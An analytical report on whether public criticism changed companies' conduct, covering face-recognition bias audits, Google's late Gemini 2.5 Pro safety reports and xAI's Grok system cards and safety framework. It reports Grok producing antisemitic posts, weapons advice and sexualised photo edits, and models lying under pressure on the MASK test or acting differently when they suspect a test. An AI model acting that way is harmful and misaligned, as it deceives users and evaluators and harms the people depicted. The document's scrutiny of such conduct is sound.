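On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through all three updated products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. They picked Amazon after news that it was promoting its face-recognition service, Rekognition, to police, and Kairos, a small private firm, because it had responded publicly to the first study. The table gives the percentage of faces whose gender each product got wrong.

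| Company | Named in February 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 0.0 | Not tested | 6.6 |
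| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 0.0 | Not tested | 8.7 |

The named companies' error rates fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for darker faces, where the study had found more errors, and by less than 4 points for lighter ones. Amazon and Kairos, which the study had not named, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

### Whether naming caused the improvement

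Five companies is a very small sample. Even if naming had no effect, the three named companies would have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten by luck, because there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five. The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name, and IBM's error rate of 17.0% is not very far from Kairos's 22.5%.

A bigger limitation is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017. Their products may not have improved while the named companies' did, or they may have started out much worse and improved just as fast. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how quickly the unnamed products were changing. The comparison shows that the industry had not solved the problem by August 2018, which makes it less likely that the named companies were just keeping up with general progress.

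IBM had begun work on its improved model before it heard from the researchers. Ruchir Puri, then chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told the MIT Media Lab in February 2018 that his team had been working on the new model for roughly eight to nine months, which means they started in about May or June 2017, half a year before the notice. He said the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had since tested it against the questions Buolamwini raised. Puri may have been playing down the audit's influence, but 66 days is a short time in which to collect half a million balanced images and build a different neural network, as he said IBM had done. The audit may have had more effect on when IBM released the model and how the company described it than on whether IBM built it.

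The case for influence is stronger for Microsoft. It released its update six months after the notice, which is long enough to gather new data and retrain a model, and it mentioned *Gender Shades* in the announcement. The evidence for Face++ is less clear. The company said the least in public, at least in English, yet its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on all of them, since none wants to be the last with a bad score. But Face++ released its new version one day after Microsoft's, too soon to have built it in response, so it must have been working on the problem already.

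*Gender Shades* also seems to have influenced Kairos, a company it never mentioned. Kairos released a new algorithm in October 2018, after the retest but before anyone had published Kairos's score. Its chief executive said the research had inspired the algorithm, according to Biometric Update.

Amazon was facing a campaign over its sales to police by the time of the retest, but its product still had the worst error rate for darker-skinned women. So general criticism of a company may do little to fix a specific fault that nobody has measured. Publishing the scores probably sped up the corrections at Microsoft and perhaps at Face++, but the case for IBM is weaker.

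### What the companies left unfixed

A company could also have tuned its product to the published test. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the portraits to any company, but the *Gender Shades* paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild the collection, and IBM tested its software on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside retest found 16.97%. The rates differed because IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

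Two years after the first study, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reassessed what the audits had achieved. Its six authors included Buolamwini, and four of the six worked at Google, which competes with the companies they tested. They built a new set of photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. In October 2019 they used it to test products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the groups on which each product did best and worst.

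| Company | Earlier public audit of gender classification | Gap on gender | Gap on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

The small gender gaps suggest that Microsoft and Amazon had not just fitted their products to the parliamentary portraits, because this test used photographs of celebrities instead. Celebrity faces are an easy test, though, because pictures of them are all over the internet and in many training sets.

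The gaps on age are more troubling. Microsoft's and Amazon's age estimates were again least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggested that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks on which someone has publicly tested them. Clarifai had a smaller gap on age, but its estimates were poor for everyone, with overall accuracy of 55% against Microsoft's 74%.

Tests of other tasks and in later years support the same conclusion. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) reused the celebrity photographs and found that accuracy on some tasks had fallen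 since the previous audit and that bias in age prediction had grown.

*Saving Face* also questioned whether gender classification was worth improving, since it can harm transgender people whether it works or fails. Microsoft later decided to retire the feature, and IBM stopped making face-analysis software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Buolamwini founded the League, so it has an interest in the audits' reputation, and its account does not show that the audits caused either decision.

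### Amazon's dispute and its pause on police use

Amazon contested the findings as soon as Raji and Buolamwini published them in January 2019. Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He said the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, which Amazon had significantly improved the previous November. He also said that guessing gender is a different function from matching a face to a name, which is the function police use. Police, he added, should rely only on matches with a confidence of at least 99%. He wrote that in Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images, accuracy on gender did not differ significantly between six ethnic groups.

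Some of this was fair. Matching and gender classification are separate functions, and a test of one can't give the error rate of the other. The 2019 celebrity test also fits Wood's claim that Amazon had improved its gender classification, although it can't show when the improvement happened. But Amazon ran its own test, and nothing in the post suggests that the software enforced the advice about confidence. The November update came two months before the paper, so the paper's publication can't have prompted it, although earlier criticism or advance word of the results could have.

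On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced that it would bar police from using Rekognition for a year. Its one stated reason was that Congress seemed ready to regulate face recognition and the pause might give lawmakers time to do so. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that the company did not say why it had acted then.

In the weeks before Amazon's announcement, protests against racism and police violence had spread across the United States after a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May. Democrats in Congress had introduced a police reform bill that would limit federal officers' use of face recognition, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recorded. Two days before Amazon's announcement, IBM told Congress that it was leaving the market for general-purpose face recognition. Microsoft then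 said that it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law regulating it.

The audits can't explain why Amazon stopped selling to police when it did, in June 2020. Amazon had resisted their conclusions for more than sixteen months, and the gap they had exposed in its gender classification had nearly vanished by October 2019, so the measured error gave Amazon less reason to stop in June 2020 than at any time before. The protests, the bill and IBM's exit fit the date much better, but their effects are hard to separate because they came within about two weeks of each other.

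The audits may still have helped make face recognition an issue when the protests began. Shareholders cited *Gender Shades* in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credited the audits along with years of pressure from investors and civil-society groups. The ACLU (2020), a civil-liberties group, pointed to the campaign it had led since revealing the police sales two years earlier. Both organisations had fought for this outcome and had reason to claim credit, but without such work the protests against the police might not have led to pressure on a software supplier.

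Amazon probably lost little business from the pause. Most police departments bought face recognition from lesser-known firms, according to The Independent, and Amazon kept serving organisations searching for missing children and trafficking victims. In May 2021 the company extended the pause "until further notice", Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. The pause had outlasted the protests, and Congress had still not passed the law that Amazon said it was waiting for.

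### Why an error rate is easier to change than disclosure

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ could correct their products without giving up anything they valued. Much of the improvement seems to have come from more varied training data, which also made the software more accurate overall, something customers already wanted. By contrast, a company that publishes a system card may have to report results that alarm customers or help competitors, and a company that lets outsiders test a product before release may have to delay the release.

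The companies' claims were also unusually easy to check, because Raji and Buolamwini needed only the portraits and the access any developer could get, not the companies' permission. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46%, but outsiders ran the test themselves and got 16.97%. Outsiders can do some of this checking on a chatbot that is already on sale, but they can't test an unreleased model or check results that a system card leaves out.

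Nearly every photograph in a face-analysis test has an agreed right answer, so a company can measure its improvement and report it as a number. Nobody has a comparable measure of how candid a system card is. Ratings of AI developers are an attempt at one, but they depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

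## Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It said the language model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google had promised the White House in 2023 and the Seoul summit in 2024 that it would report publicly on its most capable models. Journalists, campaigners and eventually 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking those promises. Google published a short card 22 days after the release and the results of its most important safety tests after 34 days. It is unclear how much of this Google would have done without the criticism.

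### The first three weeks

The first criticism came within days, when Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google never mentioned safety in its announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models might soon be able to help people build biological weapons. Google said its model was better than theirs, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it carried the same risk. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, had not replied to the newsletter's request for comment by the time it published.

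On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not published a model card. The spokesperson had not answered the magazine's question about whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model.

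On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave another explanation, telling TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. According to TIME, Doshi said that Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a card when the model launched as a finished product. But a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

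### What Google published

Google released its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, with benchmark scores and the results of a few automated tests. In text conversations, for example, the model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. The card listed tests under the company's safety framework, which cover weapons, hacking, automated AI research and deception, but gave none of the results. It did not mention outside testers. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and promised a longer technical report once the final versions were out.

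Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, and perhaps still had not when he commented. He thought Google might instead have finished but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all users had the model. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, wrote that other experts had told reporters the card left out too much for them to judge the model's risks.

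On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages and included the missing results. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, as updated on 9 May, reported that the model had not reached any "critical capability level", the point at which Google thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. But it had passed a lower alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months, so it was testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The public had been using the model for more than a month before Google disclosed this.

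The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, followed on 17 June, the day Doshi (2025) announced the final version of the model in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*. Fortune later dated a longer report to late June, perhaps because Google's list of model cards dates the final model's card 27 June. According to the technical report, a later version of the model solved half of the hardest hacking challenges, those Google rated at the level of an experienced professional.

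| | Card, 16 April | Card, 9 May version | Technical report, 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days after release | 22 | 45 | 84 |
| Dangerous-capability results | None | Four risk areas | Four risk areas |
| Hardest hacking challenges solved | Not given | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Outside testers | Not mentioned | Mentioned but not named | Mentioned but not named |

The two versions of the card lend some support to Bankston's suspicion about unfinished tests. In April, Google listed the safety-framework tests among activities "held prior to release". By 9 May, it had removed those words and moved the tests to a separate section, where it wrote that tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. That confidence would have been a reason to release the new model before testing it fully. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April had not mentioned the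 framework tests.

This does not prove that the tests were unfinished in March, since Google may only have been tidying the text, and Doshi had said that the safety tests were done. But if they were unfinished, the critics were asking for results that did not yet exist, and pressure could not have produced them immediately.

### Google's defence

Google told Fortune that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". The promises included no deadline, which helps its case. Google also seems not to have invented the exemption for experimental models to excuse this release. Google DeepMind lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote gives the reason that the model was only released experimentally.

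Users could learn little about the model from these labels, however. By mid-April, Google was calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", meaning a model opened to the public before the company calls it final. In its May update to the card, Google explained that the April preview was the same model as the experimental version from 25 March. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5*, a post for developers, that the final version also had "no changes" from the 5 June preview. If a company does not have to publish a card for a preview, it can delay the card for as long as it likes while the public uses the same software.

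Google's position on outside testing was weaker. It had promised in Seoul to explain what part outsiders played, which it could have done in a single sentence. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* found that, in the documents it published up to June, Google neither named the outside testers nor said whether any government had been involved.

### The protest and the lawmakers' letter

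PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, organised a protest outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 30 June. Its members staged a mock trial of the company. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls this the group's biggest protest yet and lists three demands:

- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for its safety reports on all future models.
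- For each release, it should name the governments and other outsiders involved in testing, and say when they tested.

A spokesperson told the *Islington Tribune* that Google DeepMind would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" (Loubser, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*). The company did not accept any of the demands.

The lawmakers' letter of 29 August repeated these criticisms. Its 60 signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), was addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive and now has 63 signatories, many from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The letter therefore shows that a small group could recruit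 politicians, but it is not evidence that Parliament was preparing to act. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that other companies also appeared to have broken their promises, and that the group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London.

The letter was a little unfair to Google, because it complained of a "minimal" card without mentioning that Google had since added detailed results. Its complaint about outside testers was better founded, and this time Google answered. A spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also said that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

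Google's naming of its outside testers is the clearest effect of public pressure in the episode. Google had avoided Fortune's question in April and left the names out of every document it published up to June, then supplied them when a magazine was about to report that 60 lawmakers wanted them. Its admission that UK AISI began testing only after the model's release is credible because it didn't help Google. A government test that starts after release can't inform the decision to release. But Google gave this information to a journalist, five months late, and did not say when the other testers had seen the model.

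Later protests at the company had broader aims, so they provide little evidence about model cards. Dazed reported that two men went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025. Marchers who passed DeepMind's offices in February 2026 wanted AI development to slow down, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*.

### OpenAI's late card and its missing one

OpenAI had also published a system card late, a month before Google. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published the system card 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. Transformer, a newsletter, and Fortune criticised OpenAI for the delay, but more briefly than they criticised Google, and OpenAI gave Transformer some information about its safety testing when asked.

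Google took about three weeks to publish, as long as OpenAI did, despite facing heavier criticism. This suggests that the criticism may not have made Google hurry, and that a company may need about three weeks to finish a late card whether or not many people are complaining. But this is only one comparison, and the products differed. OpenAI's tool was a new use of its models, whereas Google's release was its most capable model.

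Criticism had less effect on OpenAI in April, when it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety tests had found some risks. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether those risks had grown. At the end of August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) still cited OpenAI's handling of GPT-4.1 as an example of a company retreating from disclosure.

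OpenAI still published system cards, but it had decided that some models did not need one. It released a card with o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the same day that Google's overdue card appeared, and another with GPT-5 that summer. Google, by contrast, had told Fortune that its report was coming, so critics only had to ask for it. The difference suggests that public criticism works better on a company that accepts it owes a report than on one that denies it.

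### Whether the pressure made a difference

Google would almost certainly have published something without the criticism. It had published technical reports on earlier Gemini models, and it promised this one a week before Fortune's article. Outside pressure had some influence on the promise, because Google made it in reply to a reporter and after Transformer's attack, but a few days of questions are unlikely to have created the whole plan.

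The case that pressure sped up the first card is stronger. On 3 April Doshi linked the card to the model's launch as a finished product. Google did not call the model final until 17 June, but it published the card 62 days earlier, one week after Fortune's article. Google DeepMind also dates its cards for two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 10 and 15 April. Three cards in the week after the article suggest that Google was clearing a backlog because people had noticed it.

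But each of these facts could have an innocent explanation. Doshi may have meant the preview rather than the final version, in which case the card came out roughly when Google had planned. The dates for the older models may record updates to existing cards, and Google could have scheduled all three together. The criticism probably led Google to publish the card earlier, perhaps by several weeks, but without internal documents this is a guess.

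Google's expansion of the model card on 28 April addressed the critics' main complaint, but it is weaker evidence that criticism influenced the company. Google had announced on 16 April that a report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon, before anyone could complain that the card was thin. Earlier criticism may have encouraged that promise, but Google fulfilled it only twelve days later, so tests this elaborate would have been well under way when Google made it.

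PauseAI says Google published the first card "under pressure". If so, the pressure came mainly from journalists and policy experts. PauseAI's protest came 75 days after the first card and 13 days after the technical report, so it could have affected only what Google did later.

### Gemini 3 and after

Google published the model card for its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, at launch, not three weeks later as it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to a note on a saved copy of the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google posted the card on 18 November 2025, a few hours before the model came out, then took it down until the launch. Google wrote that the card contained more essential information than earlier cards, including more about the training data and intended uses.

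That month, Google also published a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, cybersecurity, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. It also describes early work on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. People had waited 34 days for results of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google was still reluctant to name its outside testers. A writer on the blog thezvi complained that the Gemini 3 safety report did not identify them. On 11 December, more than three weeks after Gemini 3's release, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models "including Gemini 3" in a post about its partnership with UK AISI. It had named the same three firms to TIME. Google met only part of the lawmakers' demand, because they had asked for the names and the dates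 of testing with every release.

The record for 2026 is more mixed. Google DeepMind lists sixteen cards for Gemini models dated between January and early November that year, including Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May and Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. But the list gives the date Google published or last updated each card, so it doesn't show whether each card was ready when the model came out.

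Some of these cards may also lack detail. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google ran its safety-framework tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro but published only a quick summary of the results. Google DeepMind keeps its full safety reports on a separate page, and a version of that page from after 17 April 2026 had one only for Gemini 3 Pro. If that was still the case after May, Gemini 3.5 had a card but no comparable report. But that version may predate Gemini 3.5, so it isn't reliable evidence about that model or Gemini 4.

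Google also became more willing to say that it was holding a product back for testing. In May 2025, its *Gemini 2.5* announcement said Google was "taking extra time" to run safety evaluations on Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, and to consult experts. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* noted that Google was still testing the Gemini 3 version of Deep Think in November. The criticism that spring may have made Google more careful, but its own tests had also just set off an alert about hacking, a good reason to be careful with a stronger version of the same model.

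Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so cards from after that date can't show that Google changed voluntarily. Gemini 3 Pro's card came out before the law took effect, which makes it the best evidence that the improvement outlasted the complaints. But by November 2025 Google knew the law was coming and had good reason to prepare for it.

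## xAI's missing and returning system cards, 2025 and 2026

Google told reporters within days that a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was coming. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, made no such promise when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. It published its first system card six weeks later, after researchers at two rival companies had publicly criticised xAI. It has since published cards for later models, some of them late, but has dropped the numerical safety limits that outsiders had used to check its conduct.

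### Grok 4 and the antisemitic posts

On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI presented Grok 4 the next evening. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Musk and his team did not mention the posts during the hour-long demonstration. Musk had addressed them earlier that day, saying the chatbot had been "too eager to please".

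xAI was quick to correct faults that any user could see. It apologised for the posts. When users noticed Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, the company changed the model's instructions and published the details. It published nothing about its safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote on 17 July that xAI had not answered Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed. The company had never joined the White House commitments of 2023, but it had signed the Seoul ones. It had released its earlier models without safety reports too.

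### The arguments of Barak and Marks

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" in posts that Al-Sibai quoted at length in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Barak argued that without a system card nobody could tell whether xAI had given Grok 4 any safety training. He said the chatbot offered advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Even R1, a weakly safeguarded model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at least sometimes required a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards). He also thought Grok's "companion mode" made users' emotional dependence on chatbots worse.

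Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He acknowledged problems at Google and OpenAI, which had also been slow to publish, but wrote that they had at least done something to assess their models before release and had documented the findings. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

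Both men worked for competitors that could gain if customers distrusted Grok. Barak acknowledged this and said it had made him hesitate to post. His employer had refused to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. But anyone could confirm that there was no card and test how Grok answered dangerous questions. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tested it and reported "no meaningful safety guardrails".

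Marks's claim that xAI had done nothing to assess safety went beyond the evidence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and as an adviser he had an interest too. The card xAI eventually published doesn't settle the matter, because it describes the versions on sale in August and doesn't date the tests.

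### The first card, August 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. Its most worrying results were in biology. On a test of practical virology, the version of Grok 4 on xAI's website answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. People had been using the model for six weeks before xAI disclosed any of this.

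xAI relied heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. With its safety instructions in place, xAI reported, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful questions in the company's own test. It did worse on a public test of malicious tasks that require a model to take actions, where its score was 14%.

Outsiders could check some of these claims on the public product. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reported that after the card came out, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin. The model began refusing about a week later. One bad answer can't disprove an average over thousands of questions, but the filters were supposed to stop exactly this kind of request.

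xAI also made the card less informative after publishing it. According to AI Lab Watch, the original named UK AISI as an outside tester. The institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. Within two days xAI deleted that paragraph and the institute's name, without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. It kept the reassuring statement that third-party testing had found Grok 4 worse at hacking than a human professional. The institute may have asked for the deletion, but neither side seems to have explained it.

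The July criticism probably contributed to the card, since xAI had published none for its earlier models. European law is a serious rival explanation, because the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025 and xAI had just said it would sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. According to the card, Grok 4 was available to customers "including in the EU". Without internal documents, it's hard to say which mattered more.

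The safety framework that xAI published on the same day is weaker evidence of the critics' influence, because the company had promised it long before Grok 4. xAI (2025) released a draft in February and said it would publish an updated version within three months. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported the delay in May, but xAI did not publish the framework for another three months.

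### A limit of one lie in two

In the August framework, xAI (2025) set a single numerical limit for the risk that people lose control of a model. xAI would release a model if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK uses 1,000 questions to measure whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the tester tells the model to act as a zoo's marketing assistant and, playing a tourist, asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same question neutrally, and the model has lied if its answers differ.

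Grok 4's rate was 43%, so it passed. AI Lab Watch objected to both the test and the limit. The mammoth question tests whether a model will lie to please whoever gave it instructions. That has little to do with whether it would pursue its own aims, which is what people worry about when they discuss losing control of AI. A model with such aims might behave well whenever it suspected a test, and it could also be honest in conversation but dangerous in other ways.

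The limit is also looser than it sounds, because a model that doesn't lie may still refuse to answer or dodge the question. An older model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases, told the truth in 14% and did neither in 23%. A model could meet xAI's limit while lying in 49% of cases and evading the question in the rest.

xAI anticipated part of this criticism. It wrote in the framework that realistic tests are hard to build, that models may behave differently when they recognise one, and that it planned to add more limits. Its limit for biological and chemical weapons was stricter, allowing a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. These are fair points, but they don't explain why xAI thought a 49% rate of lying was acceptable.

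The limit was poor, but it was still useful to critics because xAI exceeded it about a week after publishing the framework. The company released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In the model's card, xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant. The limit included no exception for programming models, but elsewhere in the framework xAI had reserved the right to weigh a release's benefits against a bad score, which gave it some basis for a defence.

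AI Lab Watch had pointed out the violation before Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, just after California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, so a breach that had brought xAI only some bad press could soon have legal consequences.

AI Lab Watch wrote in its critique that xAI had not replied, and the company's later frameworks are the closest it has come to an answer. In December 2025, within months of the California law, xAI (2025) rewrote its framework to comply. It replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with the law's definition, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. It left the limit on lying, the weakest part of the framework, unchanged despite public criticism.

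Then, in a version dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed both numerical limits. Using terms from the EU code, it said it would release models only if their risks were "acceptable", but gave no figure that outsiders could check. It may have done this to avoid another public violation, or because it agreed that the old limit was meaningless. The first explanation would be a bad sign for critics, because it would mean that exposing a broken promise had led xAI to replace it with a vaguer one.

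### Sexualised images, January 2026

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. Dataconomy had already reported in May 2025 that the chatbot would undress women in photos when asked, but there were now far more images, and governments responded within days.

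| January 2026 | Government action | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | India gives X 72 hours to act | None |
| 5th | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands an explanation by the 9th | None |
| 9th | Ofcom's deadline | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10th and 11th | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | None |
| 12th | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | None |
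| 14th | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says Grok's account will no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing |

Regulators seem to have been the more immediate cause of both changes. X introduced the first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline, after people had been complaining for well over a week. The second came after two countries had blocked the product and Ofcom had opened its investigation. X also said on 14 January that it would stop Grok from generating new images of real people in such clothing, but only where generating them was illegal. A company concerned mainly about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the change to those places.

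Public anger still mattered because it brought in regulators. Ofcom and the Indian government could have acted on similar concerns in May 2025, when Grok was undressing people in photos, but they moved quickly only after victims and journalists had made the abuse impossible to ignore. In the seven months before that, public anger without regulatory pressure had produced no lasting fix.

The scandal had no obvious effect on xAI's system cards. Grok 4's card had included no test of image editing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, reused the refusal test from that first card. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cover models that can read images but produce only text.

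### The releases of 2026

xAI's own documents contradict an August 2026 report by the online news site Forkast that the company had abandoned system cards and that Grok 4.6 was its second release in a row without one (*Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence*, 2026). By then xAI was calling itself SpaceXAI, after Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took it over.

| Model | Release | Date on the card | Delay |
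|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that the company could publish on time. The long delay for Grok 4.20 is less certain. The release date comes from an article on a little-known news site, *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, and refers to a beta, a kind of preview release.

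Grok 4.5 came out without a card. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the launch on 8 July, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, criticised the lack of safety documentation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. The complaints may have sped up its publication, but xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) also lists 14 July as the model's EU release date, so the simpler explanation is that the card was timed for the European launch. The six-day gap is hard to reconcile with SB 53 unless xAI had met its reporting duty in another document.

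Forkast's claim about Grok 4.6 was probably wrong when it appeared on 13 August. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) confirms was the release date. That date doesn't prove when the company posted the card. But xAI revised the card on 17 August and listed the changes, including corrections to four sets of results, so a first version must have existed within five days of the release. *Introducing Grok 4.7*, by Cursor, a programming-tool company that works with xAI on its models, links to an official card for that release.

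### Why the cards continued and the limits did not

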